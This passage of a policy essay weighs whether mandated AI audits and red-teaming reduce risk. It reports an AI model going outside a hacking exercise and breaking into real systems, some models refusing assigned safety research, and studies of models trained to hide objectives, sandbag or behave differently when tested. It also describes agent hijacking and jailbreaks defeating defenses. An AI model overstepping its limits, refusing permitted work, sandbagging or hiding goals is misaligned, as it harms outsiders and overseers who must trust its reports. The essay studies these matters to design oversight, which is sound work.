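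Lack of enforcement is a weaker explanation in the EU. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover and has already fined X, and nearly all the platforms have published audits. The doubts are about whether the audits test the right things. Heavier fines would not change who writes the benchmarks, and they might make a lenient auditor more valuable to a platform. But the EU has had only two rounds of audits, and a regulator that learns from the published benchmarks could demand better ones.

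Facebook's case involved failures of both enforcement and assessment. The FTC could have asked about the weakness that PwC reported in 2013, and its failure to act is an enforcement problem. But PwC's reports gave no sign of the Cambridge Analytica transfer, so they gave the FTC no reason to act on it. That information came from a newspaper, even though the government had required Facebook to pay for an assessor. When the FTC finally responded, it imposed a huge penalty and tighter rules for the assessor in the same settlement, so we can't tell which of the two made later reports more critical.

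## Whether AI evaluations and red-teaming find and lower risk

The audits of hiring tools, online platforms and Facebook mostly compared a company with its own records or benchmarks. AI evaluations and red-teaming test the system itself, so they should be harder to satisfy with paperwork. But they make people safer only if testers find real problems, developers fix them, and the fixes reduce harm in ordinary use. The evidence is strongest for the first of these steps and weakest for the last.

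### Searching for planted flaws

Nobody knows how many flaws a real AI model has, so testers can't tell how many they missed. Some researchers get around this by planting a flaw and asking other people to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a test at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to see whether auditors could find a problem deliberately trained into a model. Developers often train a model with separate software that scores its answers. The researchers taught a model about 52 invented errors in this software, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit the errors and hide that it was doing so. Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong with it.

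Three of the four teams had the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth could only send the model questions, as a customer would, and it failed. A single failure is weak evidence, and the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessors of AI companies work with publicly available products and information, so their access is closer to the fourth team's.

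Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, gave the same model to an AI system that investigates on its own. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, they report that it found the hidden goal in 13 percent of attempts. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts would usually include at least one success:

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75%

Pooling the findings of many attempts, however, raised the success rate to only 42 percent. Attempts may tend to miss the same things, and an investigator who doesn't know the answer also has to pick the right finding out of several wrong ones.

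For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as secret loyalty to one country. An AI investigator had more trouble finding behaviors taught through example conversations than those taught through documents. Some tools that worked well by themselves did little to help the investigator.

Tests for dangerous abilities can miss them if a model sandbags, meaning that it performs below its real ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, describes a game with five models. One team trained some of them to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell these from the honest ones. Only further training on correct answers consistently brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest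 models too, which produced false alarms.

Accidental flaws may be easier or harder to find than planted ones. In most of these studies, the searchers also knew there was something to find, an advantage that real auditors don't have.

### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions, is cheaper than an investigation and easier to write into a law. But a good score may not mean what its name suggests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave dozens of models a single capability score, calculated from their results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark followed it:

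Capabilities correlation = correlation, across models, between the capability score and the safety score

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability, so a developer could report progress on one of them by training a bigger model, without doing any safety work. Truthfulness scores often rose this way. Scores on other benchmarks got worse as models improved, including one that tests for knowledge useful in making weapons, so a single average of safety scores could hide a growing danger.

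A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, since more capable models may make fewer false statements, which benefits their users. Ren and colleagues objected to counting such a gain as the result of safety research. A mandate that set a pass mark on a benchmark of this kind would mostly reward scale.

Their sample consisted of models from 2024 and earlier, and later work has exposed other weaknesses. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16 percent of the benchmark papers used statistical tests to compare models, so readers often couldn't tell a real difference from noise. Developers may also train models, on purpose or not, to do well on the published tests. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes this point about benchmarks for alignment, the extent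 to which a model pursues the goals its developer intended.

Tests also become too easy. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The tasks were not hard enough to establish the upper limit of what the model could do. METR judged that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wrote that a more confident answer would require more time, tests and information from Anthropic. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were becoming harder to measure. A law that named a particular test could be out of date within months.

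Recent models also often suspect they are being tested, which makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. Their answers can also depend on who they think is asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, kept the tasks the same and changed only who the model believed it was talking to. The differences were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company.

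### What outside testers found, and what developers fixed

Testers find real problems in products that people use. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. Its testers combined two software flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

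AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software and to others by retraining the classifiers that detect dangerous requests.

These are good examples of a finding leading to a fix, but companies choose which examples to announce. Nobody publishes a full list of what outside testers reported and what happened next, so the share of findings that developers fix is unknown. Software flaws like the one in ChatGPT Agent are also the easiest kind to repair. Fixing a tendency spread through a model's weights may require new training, and the developer then has to check that the model hasn't just learned to pass the test.

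Some tests are reassuring. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) of AISI placed four models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. The testers looked for sabotage of safety research and confirmed no instances, although some of the Anthropic models often refused to do the work. They could read the Anthropic models' full written reasoning but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5, so they had a better chance of spotting a problem in the Anthropic models.

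### When the test does the harm

Tests of AI models can harm outsiders, just as lifeboat drills sometimes kill seafarers. In 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately connected the model to the internet, and Anthropic's filters against hacking were off, as is usual in such tests. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer allows internet access by default.

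Four more incidents resulted from a mistake by an outside vendor that built safety tests for Anthropic. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, and Claude broke into real systems.

Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found only three of these incidents. The company found the fourth in August while collecting files for METR, as it explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. METR's request for the files exposed a gap in the company's search before METR had drawn any conclusions.

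Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames weak operational security and two faults in the models, including a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It lists changes the company made in the month after the first disclosure. Cotra writes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some training to improve safety. Slowing training delays a developer's own work, so it is better evidence of a serious response than a promise would be. However, the slowdowns followed public incidents, so they don't show that developers react as strongly to a private report from a red team.

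### Do fixes reduce harm outside the test?

Some fixes make an attacker's job harder. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. AISI's experts looked for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around a model's safeguards on almost any dangerous biological request. They needed about ten minutes to find one for the first model and more than seven hours for the second. AISI had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

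Other defenses look strong only because their tests were weak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses, most of which had blocked nearly every attack in their inventors' tests. Attacks adapted to each defense got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time. A mandate that let developers choose the attacks would probably collect many results as misleading as the inventors'.

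A safeguard also has to be switched on to lower risk. Anthropic introduced filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. A red team attacking the public product would have encountered the filters and could have given an accurate, favorable report without detecting the gap.

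Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter stops 95 percent of harmful requests but covers only 90 percent of conversations:

Share of harmful requests stopped = 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%

That assumes harmful requests are spread evenly. Someone who knows about the unprotected route will send every request through it, and the filter will stop none of them. Anthropic itself disclosed the gap in a company-wide review, which a test of one model would not include.

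Measuring whether evaluations and red-teaming lower risk would mean counting the people hurt, hacked or defrauded with a model's help. No published study has compared those counts for models with and without outside testing. The worst harms, such as an epidemic, are too rare to count. Common harms such as fraud could be compared in principle, but criminals can switch to another company's model. The best evidence therefore concerns intermediate steps, like the clicks on fake emails in the phishing-training trial.

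### Is red-teaming security theater?

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed published red-teaming exercises and the research on them. The exercises differed in their purpose, which part of the system they attacked, who carried them out and with what resources, and what was supposed to happen after a problem was found. The researchers concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every possible AI risk comes close to security theater, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer.

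Feffer and colleagues accepted that red-teaming can be valuable and that companies may do it well in private, but they argued that outsiders learn almost nothing when a company says it "red-teamed" its model. That could mean ten contractors spent an afternoon typing insults, or specialists spent two months trying to get instructions for a nerve agent. To tell these cases apart, Feffer and colleagues proposed questions for organizations to answer before, during and after the work, covering the threat the team has in mind, the access it has, and who will act on its report.

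In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) of Microsoft's red team advise testers to begin with what a system can do and where people will use it, which supplies the scope that Feffer's team found missing. They distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking because a benchmark measures known harms, while a red team can discover new ones. They also recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair to raise the cost of an attack, but don't promise that this will make a system secure.

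The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, gives outside testers a broader role. An assessor can repeat a developer's tests, review its methods, attack its safeguards or supply expertise the developer lacks. According to the forum, repeating a test often reveals mistakes in how the developer ran it, but reviewing documents cannot, because they describe how a safeguard should work. The forum advises that developers choose when and how deeply to involve outsiders. Its members have reasons to prefer this approach, since they pay for assessments and would have to obey a mandate.

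Both replies answer the charge that red-teaming is useless, but they do less to answer the charge that the public can't tell good work from bad. A regulator reading a one-line statement doesn't know which of the Microsoft team's findings led to repairs, though the team does.

### What METR could confirm about Anthropic

Anthropic regularly publishes assessments of the dangers its models pose, and METR has reviewed several of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models in use up to July 15. One part concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Anthropic argues there that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have a severe, general misalignment that it has missed. The company rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in February.

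In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called METR's assessment relatively lightweight. They saw the internal version of the report, including examples withheld from the public, but had no wider access to Anthropic's systems. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

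Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested.

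METR has reached a similar verdict before. Its earlier reviews accepted Anthropic's conclusion partly on evidence that Anthropic's report did not contain:

| METR's review, 2026 | What METR had | Why it agreed that risk was low or very low |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, March | An unredacted report and other private material | Partly because weeks of public use had brought no major incident |
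| Automated research by Opus 4.6, May | The report and other private material | METR's own tests, and no public sign that the model had automated a key field |
| Misalignment, October | The internal report only | The models' limited abilities |
| Automated research, November | Wide access to private data | Evidence that Anthropic mostly redacted |

In the March review, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's tests for misalignment were. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the company's report alone. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no." METR expected the company to revise the report, so the review led to a correction to the report rather than to the model.

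An absence of incidents is useful evidence about a model that people have used for weeks, but it can't help an auditor who has to approve a model before release. The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited also weakens as models improve. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

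By then METR had much better access. Akinai (2026), a Japanese-language news article, reports that in mid-October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same use of its internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and office space. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from rival developers. METR could say when a redaction affected its conclusions. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who trusts METR's honesty cannot check its judgment.

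### What evaluators stand to gain

A law requiring AI evaluations would bring the organizations that run them customers, influence and, in many cases, income. Some of their staff have helped argue for such a law. Brundage and 47 colleagues wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, and at least seven of the 48 worked for METR, the testing groups Apollo Research and Transluce, or the product-testing company UL Solutions. The paper recommends that governments include AI audits in their purchasing requirements, which would create a guaranteed market much as a mandate does. It notes that its authors don't speak for their employers.

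The criticism also concerns access to models. METR says it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it depends on them for that access. For the auditor, *V* was the profit from a client's future business. A nonprofit evaluator's *V* may be continued access to information that nobody else outside the company sees, and the evaluator can fear losing it as much as a garage fears losing a customer.

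Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be one, because Anthropic can withdraw its cooperation at any time. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Accountants with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor, told Krywko that placing evaluators inside a company was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, agrees that friendships would make criticism harder, but he also thinks auditors need access to staff more than to documents.

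Cotra, who works with METR but was giving her own views, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can recognize an incompetent or overly friendly evaluator. She thinks much of the talk of "auditing" is premature because developers' safety claims are too vague to verify, a view that would make safety certificates harder to sell. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, accepts that dependence on access is a real concern but says Redwood could survive losing its official relationships with developers.

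Brundage and colleagues would also restrict the business they propose. They want evaluators to disclose financial ties and observe waiting periods before moving to or from an AI company. They call for new ways of paying auditors and a public body, modeled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. An industry seeking easy income would have little reason to ask for these restrictions, although established firms can sometimes use accreditation to keep out newcomers.

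METR's record is mildly reassuring about its independence. It criticized Anthropic's evidence in March and May, and the company gave it more access in October. Its *Progress Report* (2026), on work from March to June, concluded that AI agents inside leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without human knowledge. A group trying to please the four companies it had studied would have been unlikely to publish that finding. But this is limited evidence about a commercial market in which companies must buy an audit every year, because it comes from one evaluator at a time when developers wanted a reputation for openness.

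Developers also have interests in evaluation, which may lead them to oppose a mandate. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies use evaluations to steer governments toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. One of its examples is Anthropic's argument, in response to a 2024 California bill, that the science of evaluation was too young for prescriptive laws. The paper does not claim that the tests are ineffective. Developers can cite the uncertainty of the science to delay a law, while evaluators can cite it to ask for funding.

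### What a mandate could require now

Current methods can support some legal duties much better than others:

| Possible duty | How well current methods support it |
|---|---|
| Give assessors the weights, the training data and time with staff | Well, since testers with deep access found a planted flaw that a team without it missed |
| Let an outsider repeat the developer's most important tests | Well, though it is costly and results vary somewhat between runs |
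| State a red team's scope, access and findings, and record each fix | Well, since this is mostly record-keeping |
| Show that a model lacks a dangerous ability | Weakly, since hard enough tests are scarce and testers can't reliably detect sandbagging |
| Certify that the remaining catastrophic risk is acceptable | Not yet |

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of audit quality with four levels. They recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, for all developers of the most advanced models. They propose the second, in which auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word, as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

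The stronger federal audit proposed in Congress would require the last duty in the table, a continuing judgment that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. METR's reviews suggest that an honest judgment today would be a best guess, based on reasons that the public often can't see and that may no longer hold when the next model is released. A law that accepted such a guess could still be useful to officials. If the law instead required a pass or a fail, assessors would have to claim more confidence than their methods justify, and those most willing to do so might win the most work.

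The supply of qualified testers is another constraint. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organizations can do this work to a high standard and that no technical standards exist for it. A broad mandate would probably send many developers to new testers whose skill nobody has measured. Requiring developers to open up their systems and record fixes takes fewer specialists, so a government could impose those rules sooner and would learn something from the records even if the tests missed many problems.

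## How to test whether a mandate reduces risk or pays suppliers

Illinois's first audit of a frontier developer will not happen until 2028, so the state still has about a year to decide how to judge whether the audits work. Lawmakers rarely plan evaluations in advance. Researchers who studied car inspections and lifeboats had to work from old police reports and incomplete accident files.

### What to ask, and in what order

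The following questions apply to any safety mandate, whether it concerns ships, cars or AI.

1. What harm does the rule target, and how would the required purchase reduce it? Accident investigations and laboratory tests can answer this, and it helps to write out every step. A rear-view camera works only if the child appears on the screen, the driver looks, and the car stops in time. California's old furniture rule failed here, because in fire tests the treated foam did little better than untreated foam.
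2. Has the harm fallen, compared with what would have happened anyway? A randomized trial is the best evidence, followed by a comparison of places that adopted the rule at different times. Counts of certificates issued or faults found cannot answer this.
3. How many suppliers qualify, and what keeps others out? Useful evidence includes lists of approved suppliers, patents, and prices before and after a new seller enters.
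4. Who chooses the supplier, who pays it and who grades its work? The law and the contracts show who chooses and pays. Only a second inspection of the same thing shows whether the first was accurate.
5. What happens after a failed check? Enforcement records show how often a failure led to a repair, a fine or a lost license.
6. When will lawmakers review the rule, and what would persuade them to drop it? An expiry date or a required evaluation will be in the text of the law.

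The questions about harm come first because the others matter much less if the answers are bad.

### Why lobbying is a reason to look harder

Vendors lobby for both effective and ineffective mandates. SawStop and the flame-retardant makers both campaigned for rules that would bring them customers, but SawStop's product prevents injuries, while the treated foam provided very little fire protection.

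A vendor's lobbying is weak evidence against a mandate. In an invented example, 100 of 200 proposed mandates would work, and vendors lobby for 60 of those and 90 of the other 100. Of the 150 mandates that vendors lobby for, 40 percent would work, compared with 50 percent of all the proposals. That difference is a reason to examine a mandate more carefully, but it is far too small to settle whether the mandate would work.

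The parts of a rule that help the vendor without helping the public, such as a specification only one product meets, deserve the most attention. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, complains that the White House accord asks for independent assessments without defining who qualifies to do them. She is right that two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits, and her requests for disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent quality review would make it harder for auditors to be lenient. Minimum qualifications need a closer look, because they could favor firms that are already accredited. Desai says the work needs technical evaluators as well as assurance professionals, so a fair test of any qualification rule is whether a capable AI testing group could meet it.

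Some advocates count the vendors' growth as a benefit in itself. The European think tank interface argues for accredited outside evaluators and adds that they would fuel an assurance market that could be worth $276 billion a year by 2030. Like the British government's forecast, that figure measures the size of the industry.

### Four mandates compared

| | Car inspections | Ignition interlocks | Lifeboat servicing | SB 315 audits |
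|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the rule should reduce harm | A mechanic finds a worn part and the owner replaces it | The engine won't start if the driver has been drinking | A technician finds a faulty hook before it drops a boat | An auditor finds that a developer broke the Act or its own safety framework, and the developer corrects it |
| Has harm fallen? | Disputed, with estimates from no effect to about 5 percent fewer deaths | Probably, at least while the device is in the car | Nobody has a before-and-after count | No audits yet |
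| Number of suppliers | Many garages | A limited number of approved companies | Manufacturers' authorized staff at first, and independent firms too since 2020 | Few expected |
| Who chooses and pays | The car's owner | Usually the offender, within state rules | The shipowner | The developer |
| Who grades the supplier | State officials | State officials, who approve devices | National authorities, which authorize firms | Apparently nobody, as a routine |
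| After a failed check | The owner has to repair the car to pass | The car stays where it is | Repair, and port officials can detain a ship with serious faults | A published summary and possible fines of up to $3 million |
| Review | When legislators choose, as in New Hampshire | The driver's term ends, but the law continues | When IMO amends the rule, as it did in 2020 | No results before 2028 |

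Interlocks perform best, partly because they block the dangerous act itself. Re-arrests also returned to normal after companies removed the devices, which gave researchers a useful extra test.

The case for lifeboat servicing lacks evidence that would be easy to collect. If shipowners had to report every launch, injury and death, IMO could compare deaths per launch on ships with different service companies.

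The SB 315 audit has the most steps between the purchase and the harm. The auditor has to notice a problem and report it, the developer has to correct it, and the framework has to be strict enough for compliance to matter. If each of those four steps had a 70 percent chance of going well, all four would go well only 24 percent of the time:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

The 70 percent figure is illustrative, but it shows why a mandate can disappoint even when no part of it is badly designed.

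### How much an AI audit would have to achieve

Even when nobody can measure a mandate's effect, an analyst can calculate how large the effect would need to be to justify the mandate's cost. For illustration, suppose five developers each pay $3 million a year for audits meant to prevent a $1 billion disaster.

Total cost = 5 × $3 million = $15 million a year

Break-even cut in yearly probability = $15 million ÷ $1 billion = 0.015

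The audits cover their cost if they lower the annual chance of the disaster by 1.5 percentage points. If that chance is 2 percent without audits, they would have to reduce it to 0.5 percent, which means preventing three quarters of such disasters. If it is only 1 percent, even perfect audits would cost more than they saved.

The result depends heavily on both the cost and the harm. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that the lightest audit they describe would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the most thorough ones several million dollars a year. At the other end, the law professor Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and thinks an AI-enabled catastrophe could cost as much. The table shows the cut in yearly probability that five developers' audits would need to achieve:

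| Cost per developer | $1 billion disaster | $100 billion disaster | $16 trillion disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 6.4 million |
| $3 million | 1 in 67 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| $10 million | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 320,000 |

The $10 million row allows for costs beyond the auditor's fee, such as the time the developer's staff spend answering questions and any delay to a release.

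If $5 million of the $15 million is rent, the audits use only $10 million worth of people's time and equipment, and the other $5 million moves from developers to auditors. The break-even cut for the country as a whole therefore falls to 1 percentage point, although developers still pay the full $15 million.

The right-hand column shows the main weakness of this method. Almost any purchase looks worthwhile against a $16 trillion disaster, even a useless one, because nobody can prove that it doesn't lower the risk by one in a million. The same calculation would justify government testers or better security at the developers, so it is more useful to compare audits with those alternatives. An audit could also make things worse if a clean report persuades a developer or a regulator to relax.

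The calculation is more useful for smaller harms. Someone who supports spending $15 million on audits to prevent a $1 billion disaster has to believe that the disaster is fairly likely and that auditors would catch most of its causes, and critics can dispute both beliefs.

### Measuring disasters that rarely happen

If audits are meant to cut a country's yearly chance of disaster from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, a before-and-after comparison can't show whether they did, because a decade without a disaster is likely either way. The chance of one is 82 percent at the higher risk and 95 percent at the lower. To be 95 percent confident that the yearly chance was no higher than 0.5 percent, researchers would need about 600 years without a disaster, and AI systems change completely within a few years.

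Near misses are the best substitute when disasters are too rare to count. If a hypothetical group of developers had 20 serious security failures a year before audits and ten a year afterwards, two years of records from each period would probably be enough to show the difference. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents California's frontier AI law, SB 53, partly as a way to produce such evidence. Developers disclose how they manage risk, and public bodies check those disclosures and learn of serious incidents.

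Audits may increase the number of near misses reported, as OSHA's record-keeping fines did with factory injuries, so a successful audit rule could look like a failure in its first years. Regulators could reduce this problem by collecting reports for a year or two before audits begin. Near misses are also useful as a measure only if they share causes with the disasters they stand for. A model's escape from a test network is probably a good warning of worse escapes, but it is little evidence of whether another model would help somebody make a virus.

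Regulators can also check whether developers with poor audit reports go on to have more incidents than developers with good ones. If they do, the auditors are measuring real differences in risk. With only five large developers, this check would take years, so a government might learn faster by auditing a larger group of smaller companies and choosing by lottery which ones go first.

A modeled loss is another substitute. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the federal government has for years required insurers to estimate what hypothetical terrorist attacks would cost them, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. These estimates would make the harm figure in the break-even calculation less arbitrary, but they would not show whether audits make the harm less likely.

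### Designs that reward accuracy

Lawmakers can reduce an auditor's interest in repeat business in several ways, each of which costs something.

Assigning auditors at random is the most direct approach, since no developer can then reward leniency with another contract. A public office has to keep a list of qualified auditors and screen them for conflicts of interest, and each new auditor has to learn about the company from scratch. For AI, the main objection is that the list would be short. With only three firms, for example, there would be little to randomize, and the draw could send cybersecurity specialists to judge a biological risk. One answer is to assign only the lead auditor and let it hire specialists, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for audits that need several kinds of expertise. They also note that developers worry about secrets leaking through auditors they share with rivals.

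A pooled fee works well with random assignment, as in the Gujarat experiment. Running the fund costs little, but somebody has to set the fee. Auditors will skip work if it is too low and be overpaid if it is too high. Officials could estimate the cost of taking a wastewater sample fairly easily, but AI audits have no settled price. Asking auditors to bid for a year's work at a fixed standard would help set one, if enough of them bid.

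Back-checks are harder with AI because two honest teams can disagree. Planting flaws solves this problem because the regulator knows what the auditor should find. Suppose a good auditor finds 80 percent of planted flaws and a weak one finds 30 percent. If each is tested on five flaws, the good auditor has about a 74 percent chance of finding at least four, and the weak one about 3 percent. Five flaws would separate them fairly well, but a regulator that required four out of five would wrongly fail the good auditor about a quarter of the time.

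Building flawed models takes skilled staff and computing power, and planted flaws may not resemble real ones. A more serious objection is that the test measures skill instead of honesty, because an auditor loses nothing by reporting a flaw that a regulator planted in a practice model. To test honesty, the regulator has to plant the flaw in a model submitted for what looks like an ordinary paid audit, much as officials send undercover cars to emissions stations. A developer would have to cooperate, and the few employees who knew about the planted flaw would have to keep it from the auditor.

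Publishing each auditor's record costs little. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, proposes that auditors disclose their testing methods and standards in aggregate and issue a compact certificate or score for each client. But if the record shows how often each auditor gives a failing result, a careless developer could use it to find a lenient auditor. Back-check scores are safer, particularly if choosing a low-scoring auditor brings extra inspections, as it does for shipowners.

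Liability makes an auditor pay for a bad report. Some legal scholars want auditors to pay only if they were negligent, and others want strict liability, which applies even to a careful auditor, usually with a cap. Langenbucher argues that strict liability does not carry over from financial markets to AI. Accountants check a company against long-established rules, whereas an AI auditor could follow the best methods available and still miss a danger that nobody knew how to test for. Liability makes insurance more expensive, which auditors will pass on in their fees, and the main objection is that it may drive small testing firms away. A negligence standard with a cap avoids much of this and is still much stricter than the near-immunity in the FRONTIER Act.

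Governments could also use their own inspectors, who would have no client. This seems to have prevented injuries in California's workplaces. Taxpayers or a levy on developers would have to fund salaries that compete with those at AI companies. The main objection comes from Weil, who argues that a government with the expertise to judge private verifiers would hardly need them. But the UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire capable testers, at least in small numbers. Public inspectors can also come under political pressure, which matters when a president has publicly doubted that outsiders can audit AI at all.

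An expiry date makes lawmakers look at the rule again. If SB 315's audits were due to lapse after five years, the auditors and their supporters would have to show results to keep them. An expiry date also requires an evaluation and makes auditors somewhat reluctant to train staff for a market that might disappear. A useful rule can lapse because legislators are busy or because the companies it covers have lobbied against it. Five years would also be too short to show any effect on catastrophes, so the law should say in advance that renewal will depend on near misses and back-check scores.

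A regulator with money for only a few of these measures would probably do best with the Gujarat combination of random assignment, pooled fees and back-checks.

### Four levels of AI audit

For each of their four audit levels, Brundage and colleagues estimate the cost and describe what auditors would catch and miss:

| Level | Estimated cost | What auditors could catch | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
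| 1 | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in the company's documents | Anything the company hides, and differences between its documents and its practice |
| 2 | About $1 million or more | Sloppy practice, and test results that the company picked because they looked good | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, and secret training runs |
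| 3 | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

If a yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois is only level 1, it can't show whether a company followed its safety framework in practice, because it relies heavily on what the company's staff tell the auditor. Showing that takes at least a level 2 audit, in which auditors spend months gathering direct evidence. At $1 million each, level 2 audits of five developers would need to cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by half a percentage point to break even.

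Under the plan, if a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should also count the refusal against it. Audit findings would expire automatically once the facts behind them changed, such as after a major model update. Auditors would face stricter independence rules at higher levels, and from level 3 someone other than the developer would have to pay them.

Clients would still pay their auditors at the two levels that are possible now, which is the most important objection to the plan. Brundage and colleagues' near-term goal doesn't depend on finding another way to pay auditors. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if serious investment began soon.

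Other critics doubt that disclosure rules can make evaluators independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organizations. He finds that its employment check misses people who recently worked for a developer, have consulted for one or are waiting for a job offer. He gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator whose sister owns shares in the company he is assessing and offers him a job there at four times his salary during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman is scathing about the forum, but a stricter rule could close most of the gaps he lists.

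He also argues that the standard can't stop developers from using future access as leverage, and critics have raised the same worry about METR. A mandate could help by giving qualified auditors a legal right to access, as long as the developer doesn't choose which of them to admit.

In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva warn that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. They cite New York City's hiring law, whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do. Their first condition for a good assessment therefore concerns scope, and an audit limited to catastrophes would fail it if most people's problems with AI are unfair decisions and fraud.

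A broad assessment is expensive and vague. No single team can judge bioweapons, hiring bias and chatbot addiction well, and a duty to assess everything may produce long reports that cover each harm only briefly. Separate audits for separate harms would be easier to test, since each would have its own outcome measure.

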